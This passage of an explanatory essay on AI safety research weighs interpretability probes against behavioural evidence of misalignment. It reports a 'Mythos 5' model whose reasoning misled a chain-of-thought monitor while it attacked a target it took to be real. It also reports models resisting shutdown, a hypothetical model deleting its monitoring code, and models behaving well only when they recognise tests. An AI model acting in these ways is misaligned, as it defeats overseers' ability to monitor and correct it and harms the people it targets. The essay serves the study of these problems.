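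A reliable probe of this kind could also help catch incidents that other monitoring misses. Anthropic found that an automated monitor reading the chain of thought after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. If a probe had indicated at the same time that the model represented its target as real, the contradiction could have alerted someone.

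### Evidence that persuades other people

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has argued that evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioural to persuade people who are not already convinced. If an interpretability team told a company's leaders that a profitable model that had never done anything wrong was plotting against them, the leaders would have to trust a complicated method that they could not check and that might give false alarms. If the team instead showed them the model deleting the code that monitors it, they could see the problem for themselves, and other researchers could repeat the experiment.

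So far, experience supports him. The researchers in the shutdown dispute changed readers' minds by altering the model's situation and reporting what it did. In the Mythos 5 inquiries, the most persuasive result was that the model kept attacking someone it would have described as real, which a reader can understand without knowing anything about activations.

One objection is that behaviour often fails to persuade people too. When models resisted shutdown, their behaviour looked clearly dangerous, but they were most likely trying to finish their maths problems. Sceptics can fairly ask whether future cases have similar explanations, and a capable model with a bad aim could choose actions that have an innocent explanation, leaving people to disagree about why it acted even when they agree about what it did.

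A second objection is that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave well because of it, leaving investigators no misbehaviour to show. Internal methods can help without having to be trusted on their own. Anthropic's researchers intervened on Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals to weaken its recognition of tests, and the misaligned behaviour that followed was plain to anyone who read the model's output. Greenblatt's argument is compatible with this use of internal methods.

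People also may not need to understand a method before they accept its results. Jurors accept DNA evidence without following the chemistry, because laboratories have tested the method on samples from known sources. Researchers could build the same kind of trust in interpretability by repeatedly identifying aims that other researchers had planted in a model and kept secret. For now, the comparison supports Greenblatt's position, because planted aims can leave unusually clear traces, and success with them does not establish how often a method would be right about an aim that arose by accident.
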